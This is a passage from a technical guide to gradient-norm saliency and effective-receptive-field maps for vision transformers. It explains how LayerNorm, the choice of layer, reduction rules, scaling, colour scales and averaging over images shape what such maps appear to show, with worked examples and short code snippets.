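$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_d (\gamma_d z_d + \beta_d) = \frac{1}{D}\sum_d (\gamma_d - \bar\gamma)\,z_d + \bar\beta,$$

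where the bars denote averages over channels. The average gain drops out because the entries of $z$ add up to zero. What remains depends only on how unevenly the gain is spread. In the three-channel example, a gain of 2 on every channel leaves the mean at 0. A gain of $(1, 1, 2)$ gives a mean of 0.463, which rises to 0.466 when the last channel of $h$ goes from 6 to 7. The norm recovers some sensitivity too. *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* shows that the gain stretches the sphere on which the normalised tokens lie into an ellipsoid, and points on an ellipsoid have different lengths. The bias shifts the ellipsoid away from the origin, with a similar effect.

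*Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields* takes the token of the central patch after the final LayerNorm, averages its channels, and differentiates the average with respect to the pixels. LayerNorm's normalized channels average to zero before the gain is applied, so in a trained model the gradient depends on how the gain varies across channels. This variation defines a legitimate direction to measure, but not one chosen deliberately, and two models may produce different maps partly because their gains differ.

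The recipe fails for an untrained model. LayerNorm gains normally start at 1 in every channel and biases at 0, so the channel mean of its output is zero for every image, and the map can contain only rounding error. The paper reports that the maps of untrained models of different sizes did not differ. If the code followed the published formula and the gains had their usual starting values, that result is not evidence about the receptive fields. Reading the token before the final LayerNorm, or replacing the channel mean with a random direction, would fix the problem.

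LayerNorm barely changes the direction of the gradient for most other output directions. Dunefsky and Cohan compared gradients of fixed weighted sums of a language model's scores, computed with and without LayerNorm. The cosine between the two was never below 0.998, though LayerNorm changed the gradients' size. They also prove that for a normally distributed random direction, the expected angle between that direction and its gradient through LayerNorm is below $2\arccos\sqrt{1 - 1/(D-1)}$, or about 4.1 degrees for 768 channels. The angle is small because LayerNorm removes only two directions, the all-ones vector and the centred token itself, and a random direction in such a large space hardly overlaps with either. The channel mean and the norm are exceptions because they coincide with those two directions.

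A class score is much safer, although training tends to align the classifier's weight row for the predicted class with the tokens of that class, and LayerNorm's backward pass removes the aligned part. If the cosine between the row and the normalised token is 0.3, about 95% of the row's length remains.

There is also evidence that the norm can be useful after normalisation. Liu and colleagues differentiate the length of a language model's final, normalised token. They interpret this length as the model's confidence, because lengthening the token multiplies all the scores by the same factor and makes the predicted probabilities more peaked. To test the resulting ranking of input tokens, they set the top 5%, 10% and 20% to zero and measured how far the log-probability of the correct word fell. Across six models and two datasets, this ranking matched or beat the one obtained by differentiating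 the correct word's score in nine of twelve comparisons, though several differences were tiny.

Their models use RMSNorm with a learned gain, without which the length could not vary. The result shows that the direction left over by the gain can rank words sensibly in those models. That direction may not be special, since any direction might work about as well if some input tokens have large Jacobians overall. Repeating the test with random directions would distinguish the two explanations.

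### Length inside a pre-norm network

Taking the norm before a LayerNorm avoids the vanishing gradient, but in a pre-norm network it is less clear what the map means, because each sublayer receives $\mathrm{LN}(y)$ rather than $y$. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) states that multiplying a token by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every channel, leaves the normalised token unchanged. Making $y$ longer without changing its direction therefore leaves the next sublayer's input unchanged, apart from the effect of $\epsilon$.

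It follows from the definitions that a receptive-field map ranks patches by their effect on the output token's length, which the next sublayer discards. The map does not measure their effect on the token's direction, on which that sublayer's input depends. A bright patch may still matter, because a change that lengthens a token will usually change its direction as well.

The token's length does matter in later layers, because the residual path is not normalised. The longer the token, the less a sublayer's addition turns it. For example, an addition of length 5 perpendicular to the token turns a token of length 10 by 27 degrees and one of length 20 by 14 degrees. Patches that lengthen a token in an early block can thus reduce the influence of all later blocks on its direction.

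In the standard vision transformer, only the final LayerNorm and the classifier follow the last block. With no further additions to the CLS token, its length after block 12 has practically no effect on the class scores, but a receptive-field map of the token still measures changes in that length. For the last block, a class score or a difference between two scores is a better choice. To map everything that reaches the next sublayer from an earlier block, one can estimate the Frobenius norm from random projections of $\mathrm{LN}(y)$ instead of $y$, which excludes the directions that LayerNorm discards.

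| Output quantity | Question it answers | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Norm or squared norm of the output token | Which patches make the token longer or shorter? | Gradients near zero before scaling, typically after a LayerNorm; the map changes with numerical precision |
| Channel mean | Which patches raise or lower all channels together? | The same, and most severe when the gain is equal in all channels |
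| Sum of positive activations | Which patches change the channels that are now positive? | The map jumps when channels change sign under a tiny change to the image |
| Class score | Which patches change the score of this class? | Maps for different classes look alike |
| Difference between two class scores | Which patches shift the balance between these two classes? | The map changes greatly with the choice of rival class |
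| Training loss | Which patches change the penalty for this label? | Gradients near zero on confidently correct images; a few errors dominate an average |
| Distance from the original output | None, because the gradient is always zero | Zero or rounding error for every patch |
| Frobenius norm of the Jacobian | Which patches move the token in any direction? | The estimate changes with new random vectors; the token's own patch outshines the rest |

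## Choosing the layer and the input at which the gradient is read

One can differentiate the output quantity with respect to the pixels, the image tokens entering the first block, or those entering any later block. All of these choices can produce a heatmap that fits over the photograph, so readers can't tell from the heatmap alone where the gradient was read.

### One block or the whole network

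A *one-layer map* runs from an output token back to the tokens that enter the same block, like the receptive-field maps of Tao and colleagues. A *whole-network map* runs from the last block back to the image. If $B_\ell$ is the Jacobian of all the tokens leaving block $\ell$ with respect to all the tokens entering it, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial z_{12}}{\partial z_0} = B_{12}\,B_{11}\cdots B_1.$$

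Such a product can rank the patches quite differently from its last factor. Suppose a network has two patches, $a$ and $b$, each represented by one number. The first block leaves $a$ unchanged and replaces $b$ with $0.9a + 0.1b$. The second block outputs 0.2 times the first token plus 0.8 times the second. A one-layer map of the second block is four times as bright at $b$'s position as at $a$'s. But the whole-network map gives patch $a$ a gradient of $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.92$ and patch $b$ only 0.08, because after the first block the number at $b$'s position comes mostly from $a$.

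If the second block multiplied the first token by −0.72 instead of 0.2, the two routes from patch $a$ would cancel, and the patch would be black on the whole-network map even though the one-layer map would be bright at both positions. Gradient norms have no sign, so multiplying one-layer maps together cannot reproduce the whole-network map.

*Attention rollout* multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers, after mixing each with the identity to account for the residual connection. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) found in *SkipPLUS* that products of this type can shrink to almost nothing. One variant gave nearly all-zero maps on ViT-Base and did worse than a random ranking of the patches, though it was competitive on EVA Large. A backward pass multiplies the exact Jacobians, with the residual connection at full weight, so this failure does not directly apply to gradients.

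Whole-network maps, by contrast, can be noisy. Mehri and colleagues also tested DecompX, which tracks each token's contribution through the network. Its maps were noisy when the tracking started in the first few layers and considerably better when it started later. Their SkipPLUS technique computes a map from each layer in the second half of the network to the output, then adds the maps up. They judged the results by deleting or inserting patches in order of their brightness on the map and by comparing the maps with object outlines. DecompX with SkipPLUS came first in nearly all of these tests.

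The comparison did not include gradient norms. The closest method tested multiplies each token by its gradient and sums over the channels, and it was also among the best when combined with SkipPLUS. The middle of the network is therefore a sensible place to try reading a gradient-norm map, but the norm discards the sign that the other two methods keep, so the benefit may not transfer.

### What a grid position stands for in a deep layer

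The image tokens that enter block 11 have already passed through ten attention sublayers. A bright square at the top left of a layer-11 map means that the output is sensitive to the vector at that position. Some of that vector's content may come from the bottom right of the photograph, so the map shows sensitivity to positions in layer 11, not to regions of the image.

How misleading this is depends on how much the tokens have mixed. Brunner and colleagues estimated that by BERT's last layer, a token's own input word contributes about a tenth of its content. For vision transformers, Raghu and colleagues compared final-block tokens with input patches using CKA, a score that is high when the same images are similar to each other in both sets of vectors. Tokens away from the edge of the image were most similar to their own patch, while tokens at the edge were also similar to other edge patches.

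This held for networks that classify from a CLS token. When Raghu and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify from the average of its final tokens, the link between position and content was much weaker. They then trained a simple classifier on single image tokens. At the final layer, it did poorly on tokens from the CLS model and well on tokens from the averaging model, which is consistent with the CLS model's tokens staying local and the averaging model's tokens containing information about the whole image.

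Choi (2023), in *Adversarial Normalization*, likewise argues that output tokens retain the image information of their own patch. Results from Grad-CAM support this indirectly. Grad-CAM weights each channel of a layer by its average gradient, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive values. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, applied it to the tokens entering the last block of ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches). On 1,000 images, 56% of the resulting maps' total brightness fell inside the object's outline, against 18% for a random map. The maps could hardly have done so well if the tokens had lost all connection to their positions.

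A map from a deep layer still cannot safely be read as a map of the image. A token can resemble its own patch more than any other single patch even though the other 195 together supply most of its content. Averages can also hide exceptions, such as high-norm tokens.

A second backward pass can trace a bright position back to the image. Let $h_i$ be the token at position $i$ entering block 11, and $g_i$ the gradient of the output quantity with respect to it. Back-propagating from $g_i \cdot h_i$ to the image, with $g_i$ held constant, gives a map of which patches affect token $i$ in the direction that matters to the output. The signed gradients for all 197 tokens sum exactly to the whole-network gradient.

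### The peak that the residual connection creates

When the output token is an image token, its own patch usually outshines the rest. An attention sublayer adds a correction $a_i$ to the token it receives, so $y_i = x_i + a_i$. The Jacobians are

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_i} = I + \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j} = \frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_j} \quad (j \neq i).$$

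Only the token's own Jacobian contains the identity matrix $I$. Suppose attention is uniform, with a weight of 1/197 on every token, and each value path has a gradient of norm 1 before weighting. If we ignore changes in the attention weights, the gradient norm is about 0.005 for every other patch and about 1 for the token's own patch. After dividing by the maximum, the map shows one bright square on a black background, as if the token attended only to itself. This peak would disappear only if the rest of the token's own Jacobian happened to cancel $I$.

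A map of the CLS token has no such peak, because the identity term is part of the CLS token's dependence on itself, which the map leaves out.

The central peak in Raghu and colleagues' effective receptive fields has the same cause. In ViT-B/32, which uses 32-pixel patches, the central patch dominated the maps taken after the residual sum, but not those taken before it in the later attention sublayers. These sublayers therefore gather information from across the image.

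For the MLP sublayers, the maps before the residual sum looked like the maps after it. This is because an MLP processes one token at a time, and that token already contains the residual copy from the attention sublayer below, so reading the gradient before the MLP's own sum does not remove that copy.

To separate the two contributions within one attention sublayer, one can choose a direction $v$ and use it for both readings:

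```
a = attention(norm1(x))            # the correction, before the sum
y = x + a                          # after the sum
v = (y[i] / y[i].norm()).detach()
before = grad(v @ a[i], x, retain_graph=True)
after  = grad(v @ y[i], x)         # differs from before only in row i
```

The two gradients agree at every position except the token's own, where they differ by exactly $v$. Blanking that position therefore loses only one number per output token, which can be printed beside the map. When the output quantity is the norm, the two gradients no longer agree at the other positions, because $a_i$ and $y_i$ generally point in different directions, so the two maps measure different things.

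When the gradient is traced through several blocks, the two maps differ at every position. The map before the residual sum shows what the last attention sublayer adds, so it is the one to use for claims about how far attention reaches. The map after the sum also includes everything the token gathered in earlier layers, which makes it suitable for claims about what the token depends on. Publishing both lets readers see how much of the central peak comes from the residual path, whereas a bright centre is not evidence of local attention if only the map after the sum is available.

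### Pixel gradients and token gradients

A whole-network map can stop at the tokens entering the first block or go one step further, to the pixels. Write $p_i$ for the 768 pixel values of patch $i$ and $E$ for the learned matrix that turns them into a token. The position embedding is a constant, so it drops out of the derivative. If $g_i$ is the gradient with respect to the token, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

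$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial p_i} = E^\top g_i = \sum_k g_{ik}\,e_k,$$

where $e_k$ is the $k$-th row of $E$. Each row has one weight for every pixel and colour channel in the patch, so one can display it as a small image, or filter. The pixel gradient inside any patch is thus a weighted sum of the same 768 filters. Stripes or blobs in a pixel map may look like detail that the network picked out of the photograph, but they partly reflect the filters.

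The patch embedding can also change which patches are brightest. Suppose each patch has two pixels and the embedding has two filters, (3, 3) and (0.1, −0.1). A token gradient of (1, 0.1) then gives a pixel gradient of (3.01, 2.99), and a token gradient of (0.1, 1) gives (0.4, 0.2). Both token gradients have length 1.005, so the two patches are equally bright on a token map. On a pixel map, the first is more than nine times as bright as the second, because a pixel change of the same size can move its token much further along the token gradient.

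These effects follow from the algebra, but their strength in a particular network has to be measured. One check is to replace each $g_i$ with a random vector of the same length and multiply by $E^\top$ again. If the texture inside the patches looks much the same, it comes from the filters.

In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, 30% of the total plain pixel gradient of the class score fell inside the object's outline for ViT-B/16, compared with 44% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the patch embedding, but it is a reason to expect less from pixel maps of a vision transformer.

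For questions about patches, the token gradient is simpler because it needs no rule for combining pixels. Pixel gradients suit questions about actual changes to the image, and they allow a vision transformer to be compared with a convolutional network, which has no patch tokens. The size of a pixel gradient depends on how the pixels are scaled. Nishankar and colleagues divide the colour channels by standard deviations between 0.224 and 0.229 before running the network, so a gradient with respect to the original values is about 4.4 times as large as one with respect to the rescaled values.

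### Where the gradient vanishes or becomes uniform

If the classifier receives only the CLS token, the image tokens output by the last block do not affect the class score, so their gradient is exactly zero. *Class Activation Map (CAM) Visualization*, a documentation page for the image-model toolbox MMPretrain, advises against using the last block's output for this reason.

In the last block, the gradient is zero at the image tokens from the attention sublayer's output onwards. After that sublayer, the MLP processes each token separately, so nothing in an image token can reach CLS. The last usable place to read the gradient is the block's input, or the LayerNorm just before attention, which is where Nishankar and colleagues read it.

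In earlier blocks, the LayerNorm before attention is a poor substitute for the block's input. The residual path bypasses it, so a gradient read at its output in block 6 captures only the image tokens' influence through block 6's attention. It leaves out what later blocks receive from the same tokens through the residual path.

If a network averages its 196 final image tokens and passes the average directly to the classifier, every final token gets the same gradient, 1/196 of the gradient with respect to the average. The saliency map is then uniform whatever the image shows. Reading the gradient one block earlier avoids this.

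The final image tokens of a CLS network are also doubtful choices for the output token of a receptive-field map. The classifier never uses them, so the map describes a vector that has no effect on the prediction. Cheng (2025) describes these tokens as untrained for the same reason. The last block's weights are trained through CLS, but a classification loss on CLS alone does not directly constrain what the final image tokens contain.

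### How often papers leave the choice unstated

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, checked how published work handles these choices. They screened about 550 papers from major computer-vision and machine-learning venues and from the journal IEEE Access, and found 175 that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, where a layer's output is already a grid of features. In a transformer, its user must pick a tensor (an array of numbers inside the network) to take the place of that grid. The audit sorted the papers by what they offer in support of the adaptation:

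| Support for the adaptation | Papers |
|---|---|
| Cites only Grad-CAM work for convolutional networks | 101 |
| Justifies the adaptation, or names an earlier one that it uses | 26 |
| Cites an adaptation for transformers without stating that it uses it | 18 |
| Cites only a code library | 17 |
| Cites nothing on Grad-CAM | 13 |

The audit does not count how many of the 175 papers fail to name the tensor, and a missing citation is only indirect evidence that a paper leaves it out. Even the 26 best-documented papers have gaps. For five of their 13 distinct methods, Wall and colleagues could not tell exactly where in the block the tensor came from.

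The omission matters because different choices produce different maps. ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, and reading the gradient at six places in each block with two ways of weighting it already gives 144 combinations. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some concentrated on the dog, others highlighted the surroundings or looked almost inverted, and some from the last layer were nearly blank. One photograph cannot show how common each outcome is, but it shows that an author could pick the most convincing map and truthfully call it Grad-CAM.

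Gradient-norm maps leave the same choices open, and a caption can specify most of them. For example, a caption could read "ViT-B/16 with a CLS classifier; norm of the CLS token leaving block 11, differentiated with respect to the 196 image tokens entering block 11, before that block's first LayerNorm; Euclidean length over 768 channels." For a map of an image token, the caption should also specify whether the output is taken before or after the residual sum, and whether the token's own position is blank.

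## Normalising and displaying the map

A backward pass returns 768 numbers for each image token, but a heatmap has only one colour per patch. Whoever draws the map has to reduce each gradient to one number, scale the 196 results and assign colours to them. These choices can change what the map appears to show, even when the gradients are the same.

### From 768 numbers to one

Let $g$ be the gradient of the output quantity with respect to an image token $x$. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) lists four reductions in use for language models, which apply equally to image tokens:

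| Reduction | Formula | What it measures | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | $\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2}$ | Effect of moving the token in the most effective direction | Sign |
| Sum of absolute values | $\sum_k \lvert g_k\rvert$ | Effect of moving every channel by the same amount, each in its more effective direction | Sign |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{768}\sum_k g_k$ | Effect of raising all channels together, divided by 768 | Channels with opposite signs cancel |
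| Dot product with the token | $\sum_k g_k x_k$ | Effect of lengthening the token in proportion | Every change perpendicular to the token |

Compared with the Euclidean norm, the sum of absolute values favours gradients spread over many channels. One entry of 10 and four entries of 5 both give a Euclidean norm of 10, but their sums are 10 and 20. The signed mean can be zero even when the gradient is not. Entries of 3 and −3 average to zero, although moving those two channels in opposite directions would change the output quickly.

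In a standard vision transformer, this cancellation is complete. Because of LayerNorm, adding the same amount to every channel of an image token changes no other token. If the output quantity comes from the CLS token, each image token's gradient entries therefore sum to zero, and a map of signed means contains only rounding error. The dot product fails similarly when the map covers a single block. LayerNorm also removes a token's length, so lengthening an image token has practically no effect on the CLS token leaving the block. Both results follow from the algebra and apply to gradients read at a block's input. With RMSNorm, only the dot product fails.

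*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compared the four reductions on text classifiers trained with added examples in which artificial marker words determined the label. These classifiers labelled at least 99.7% of new examples of this kind correctly, while models trained without the added examples scored 50%, so a faithful map should rank the markers first. The table shows what share of the top-ranked words were markers, for BERT and for an LSTM (an older recurrent network). Each range covers nine combinations of dataset and marker rule.

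| Reduction | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean norm | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.87–1.00 | 0.29–1.00 |
| Signed mean | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Dot product | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |

This is good evidence for using a norm with transformers, though it comes from text and from one training run per model. The signed mean may have scored low for the same reason as in vision transformers. BERT applies a LayerNorm to its input embeddings, so if Bastings and colleagues took the gradient before that step, the signed means were mostly rounding error. Such errors tend to be largest where the gradient is largest, but their sign is arbitrary, so a marker would reach the top of the ranking about half the time at best.

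The norm has two weaknesses. If the output quantity is a class score, a patch that raises the score and one that lowers it can be equally bright. Noise also gives a patch a positive norm, even when the patch has no other gradient. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) followed the derivatives of a convolutional network between two images that look identical to a person, and found that the derivatives fluctuated strongly. If such fluctuations add independent noise of size $s$ to each of a patch's 768 channels, a patch with no other gradient has a norm of about $\sqrt{768}\,s \approx 27.7s$. A patch with a genuine gradient of length $10s$ reaches only about $\sqrt{10^2 + 768}\,s \approx 29.5s$, because the two parts add as squares. Among 196 patches of pure noise, the norms typically range from about $25.8s$ to $29.6s$, so the patch with the genuine gradient would not stand out.

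### Six ways to scale one map

Suppose 195 of the 196 gradient norms are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, and the last one is 50. Vision transformers produce such outliers, often at high-norm tokens. The table gives the scaled values of the weakest token, the strongest ordinary token and the outlier.

| Rule | Weakest (0.9) | Strongest ordinary (1.1) | Outlier (50) | Appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
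| Divide by the maximum | 0.018 | 0.022 | 1 | One bright patch on black |
| Divide by the sum | 0.0037 | 0.0045 | 0.204 | The same, if the colours run from 0 to the largest value |
| Min-max: subtract the minimum, divide by the range | 0 | 0.004 | 1 | One bright patch on black |
| Cap at the 99th percentile, divide by the cap | 0.82 | 1 | 1 | Nearly uniform |
| Cap at the 99th percentile, then min-max | 0 | 1 | 1 | Full-contrast speckle |
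| Logarithm, with colours running from 0.1 to 100 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.90 | Even grey with one light patch |

Dividing by the maximum makes the output appear to depend on a single patch, even though the other 195 norms add up to 195, almost four times the outlier's 50. Capping at the 99th percentile hides the outlier by giving it the same colour as a token with a norm of 1.1. A reader could not infer the norms from either map alone.

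The percentile cap comes from pixel maps. Smilkov and colleagues recommend it because a few extreme pixels can leave the rest of a map almost black, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same reason. The top 1% of a 224 by 224 pixel map is about 500 pixels, but the top 1% of a 196-token map is about two tokens, so one more outlier can change the cap sharply. With the interpolation that most software uses, one outlier of 50 gives a cap of 1.1, two give 3.5, and three give 50, which leaves the rest of the map almost black again.

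Stronger clipping can make small differences look like a pattern. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) raises all values below the 80th percentile to a common floor, caps those above the 99th, and stretches the remaining range over the full colour scale. In the example, this would show 39 patches of varying brightness on a black background, even though their original values, apart from the outlier, would differ by less than 4%.

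Min-max scaling has the same effect on the norm's floor. Dividing the pure-noise map by its maximum gives values from about 0.87 to 1, which look almost uniform, but min-max scaling stretches those values to fill the whole range from 0 to 1.

A logarithmic colour scale turns equal ratios into equal steps, so both outlier and ordinary tokens stay visible. The scale needs a lower limit because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, but if the limit is very low, differences between tiny values take up as much of the colour range as differences between large ones.

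### Sizes computed from scaled maps

Some papers also compute the size of the receptive field, and the scaling can change the result. *Scalable data-driven modeling of microstructure evolution by learning local dependency* (2025), which studies convolutional networks that simulate materials, counts the pixels whose gradient exceeds 1% of the maximum. In the example, this rule counts all 196 tokens if the outlier is 80 but only the outlier if it is 120, because the threshold rises from 0.8 to 1.2 while the ordinary tokens stay the same.

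*Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* measures a map's size by its spatial variance, the average squared distance from the map's centre of mass, weighted by brightness. It applies min-max scaling before dividing the map by its sum. Only subtracting the minimum can change the variance, because the other steps divide every value by a constant. If the outlier lies at the centre of the grid and the small differences among the other tokens are random, the square root of the variance is 5.1 patch widths without the subtraction and 3.1 with it, because the subtraction removes most of the even background.

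The subtraction probably did little harm in that study because it used the absolute gradients of individual pixels, some of which are bound to be close to zero. Token norms rarely get that small, and under global attention the background that min-max normalisation removes may be the long-range dependence the map is meant to measure.

### Comparing images, layers and models

Dividing each map by its own maximum allows comparisons of shape but not of strength. *Mamba meets crack segmentation* (2024) computes effective receptive fields by setting negative values to zero, summing over images and channels, and dividing by the maximum "for comparability across all the models". The results show which model has the more concentrated map, but a model whose output hardly responds to the image can look as sensitive as any other. Nishankar and colleagues state a narrower aim for their min-max scaling,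 which is to have their metrics assess how a map distributes its values over the image rather than how large those values are.

Scaling two class maps separately can reverse a comparison between them. To show which parts of an image favour one class over another, Smilkov and colleagues scale each class map to the range from 0 to 1 and subtract one from the other. Suppose the gradients for "cat" at three patches are 4, 2 and 0, and those for "dog" are 1, 1 and 0. At the middle patch, the cat score is twice as sensitive as the dog score. After scaling, that patch has a value of 0.5 for cat and 1 for dog, so the difference map shows it favouring "dog". Subtracting before scaling avoids this.

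Maps of different images from the same model can share one colour scale. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (Tětková, Dreier and colleagues, 2024) divides a whole set of maps by their common maximum, or by the 99th percentile of the set to limit the effect of outliers. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also computes its percentile limits over a set of images.

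Even on a shared scale, comparing layers requires a correction for token length. In a pre-norm block, doubling the length of an image token leaves the normalised token unchanged but halves the gradient with respect to the original token, so a layer with longer tokens can look less sensitive when it isn't. Multiplying each gradient norm by the length of its token removes this effect within a block. The product measures the response to a given percentage change in the token, which also makes it better for comparing models.

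Scaling can also make rounding error look like a real map, as it does for the norm of a normalised token. If the colour of each patch shows the absolute value of its signed mean, four patches might give numbers like these:

| Patch | Gradient norm | Scaled | Rounding error | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.45 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.30 |
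| D | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.05 |

Nobody could tell by eye which scaled column is the real one, so this code prints the unscaled range first:

```
r = g[1:].norm(dim=1)                    # keep the unscaled norms
print(r.min(), r.median(), r.max())
limit = all_norms.quantile(0.99)         # one limit for all images
heatmap = (r / limit).clamp(max=1).reshape(14, 14)
imshow(heatmap, vmin=0, vmax=1, interpolation="nearest")
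```

### Drawing the grid

A token map has 196 values, but a 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels to colour. Many papers use interpolation to give every pixel a value. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), a study of models that control robots, enlarges its token grid by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring patches, and describes the result as a continuous saliency map. The smooth transitions come from the interpolation, since each patch has only one value.

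Bilinear interpolation turns a single bright 16-pixel patch surrounded by zeros into a blob 32 pixels across, with about 44% of its total brightness outside the patch. A contour drawn at half the blob's maximum is a rounded diamond. Across several patches, such contours can seem to follow the outline of an object, although the map has no detail finer than 16 pixels. Interpolation also affects scores computed from the map. *Embodied Interpretability* reports the share of brightness that falls on irrelevant parts of the scene, and interpolation moves some brightness across the boundaries of those regions. Drawing each patch as a square of uniform brightness avoids both problems.

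Smilkov and colleagues observe that how values are assigned colours can strongly affect the impression a map makes. The rainbow scale "jet" runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. Its lightest colours are in the middle, so patches of medium sensitivity stand out more than the most sensitive ones, and abrupt changes of hue suggest boundaries where the values rise smoothly. A scale that gets steadily lighter is safer for gradient norms. For signed values, the neutral colour should be at zero. A half-transparent overlay mixes the map's brightness with the photograph's, so a bright sky can look sensitive. Placing the map beside the photograph prevents this.

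The choice of images can mislead readers more than the colour scale. If one map in ten happens to fall neatly on the object, an author with 100 images has about ten convincing figures to choose from. Tao and colleagues selected their images at random. Smilkov and colleagues show three images where their method made a large difference and three where it made little, and put more than 200 others online. Another option is to rank all the maps by a score and print the best, the median and the worst.

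### What the caption should state

Besides the output quantity and the place where the gradient was read, a caption should give the reduction, the scaling rule and its limits, the range of the unscaled values, the method of enlargement and the way the images were chosen. For the example with one outlier, it could continue:

"Each patch is coloured by the Euclidean norm of its gradient over 768 channels. The colour scale is linear from 0 to 1.1, the 99th percentile over all eight images shown, and white outlines mark patches above this limit. In the first image, the unscaled norms range from 0.9 to 50, with a median of 1.0, in single precision. Each patch appears as one flat square, without interpolation. The images were drawn at random from the ImageNet validation set."

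## Averaging over images to estimate an effective receptive field

A gradient map describes a network's response to one image, so a claim about the network in general, such as how far away its tokens draw information from, needs an average over many images. To estimate an effective receptive field (ERF), researchers usually pick a central output unit, compute its gradient map for each image and average the maps.

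### The convolutional case

Luo and colleagues set the gradient to 1 at the central output unit and to 0 at all others, then back-propagate to the pixels. In a linear network, the resulting pixel gradient is the same for every image. With nonlinear units, it varies from image to image, so they report most results as averages over inputs.

Averaging can also make the gradients cancel out. If the weights are random with a mean of zero, the average gradient is zero at every pixel, so Luo and colleagues use the gradient's variance instead. At each step back through a layer of width $k$, the variance at a pixel is the sum of the variances in a $k \times k$ window, multiplied by the variance of the weights. Over $n$ layers, this produces the same bell curve as equal weights do. The curve's standard deviation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so it shrinks relative to the theoretical field's width, from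 about an eighth after ten 3 × 3 layers to about a sixteenth after forty.

Their measurements roughly agree with the theory. On logarithmic axes, the width of the ERF rose with depth at a slope of 0.56 (the theory predicts 0.5), and its share of the theoretical receptive field fell at a slope of −0.43 (the theory predicts −0.5).

Training increased the diameter of the ERF from 100 pixels to almost 150 in a residual network for labelling street scenes, which had a theoretical field of 505 by 505 pixels. The formula for random weights therefore describes a network only before training, and the ERF of a trained network has to be measured.

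### What one image contributes

A network that edits photographs shows clearly how much a map depends on the image. *A General Decoupled Learning Framework for Parameterized Image Operators* (2019) examines a convolutional network that smooths an image by an adjustable amount. At a point away from any edge, stronger smoothing widens the ERF, and most of the pixels in it lie inside the object's boundary. At a point on a strong edge, the ERF stays small at every setting. The network uses the same weights at both points, so the difference comes from the image.

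Averaging over many photographs can hide how the receptive field varies between images. If the central point has a wide field in half the images and a narrow one in the rest, the average shows a bright core on a dim plateau, which matches neither group. Object-shaped fields also blur together because the objects differ in shape and position. Printing a few single-image maps beside the average helps show this variation.

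The number of images needed depends on how much the maps vary from image to image. If the images are independent and a patch's gradient norm has a standard deviation of half its mean, the standard error of the average is about 9% of the mean for 32 images and about 0.2% for 50,000. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* uses 29 frames of a single object rotating on a white background, so its averages may reflect that object as much as the network.

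### Rules for sign and scale

A pixel's gradient can be positive or negative, so averaging over images requires a rule for combining the values. The table applies four rules to three hypothetical pixels. The first has a gradient of 0.4 in every image, the second has gradients drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the third has a gradient of −1 in every image.

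| Rule | Always 0.4 | Random around 0 | Always −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average with signs | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| Set negative values to zero, then average | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Average the absolute values | 0.4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Average the squares, then take the root | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging signed gradients hides a pixel whose effect is strong but changes direction between images. Dropping negative values hides a pixel that always lowers the output, even though the sign is often arbitrary. If the output is the channel mean, for example, a decrease is as meaningful as an increase. Absolute values or squares are safer for measuring reach. But if the map shows squares without taking the root, the field looks narrower, because a pixel with a tenth of the peak gradient appears at a hundredth of the peak.

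The result also depends on how the colour channels are combined. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 3, −2 and −1, averaging them gives 0, but dropping the negative values before adding gives 3.

Gradient norms of image tokens are never negative, so they don't cancel when averaged over images, but averaging more images does not remove their noise floor. A faint, even background in an averaged token map is therefore weak evidence of long-range dependence.

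The scale of each map matters as well. Suppose that in nine images, the target patch and a distant patch both have a gradient norm of 1, and that in a tenth image the norms are 100 and 0. In a plain average, the distant patch is 8% as bright as the target. If each map is first divided by its sum, the figure is 82%. The plain average weights each image by how strongly the network responds to it, whereas the scaled average describes how sensitivity is typically distributed. For questions about reach, the scaled version is usually the better choice:

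```
total = 0
for image in sample:
    r = gradient_norms(image)      # 196 unscaled norms
    total = total + r / r.sum()    # equal weight per image
erf = total / len(sample)
```

### What averaged maps show for vision transformers

Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Understanding Gaussian Attention Bias of Vision Transformers Using Effective Receptive Fields*, give a full recipe for vision transformers. Starting from $Y$, the channel mean of the central patch's final token, they average its gradient over the three colour channels, set negative values to zero and average over a set of images $S$:

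$$R = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c=1}^{3}\left[\frac{\partial Y}{\partial x}\right]_c\right)$$
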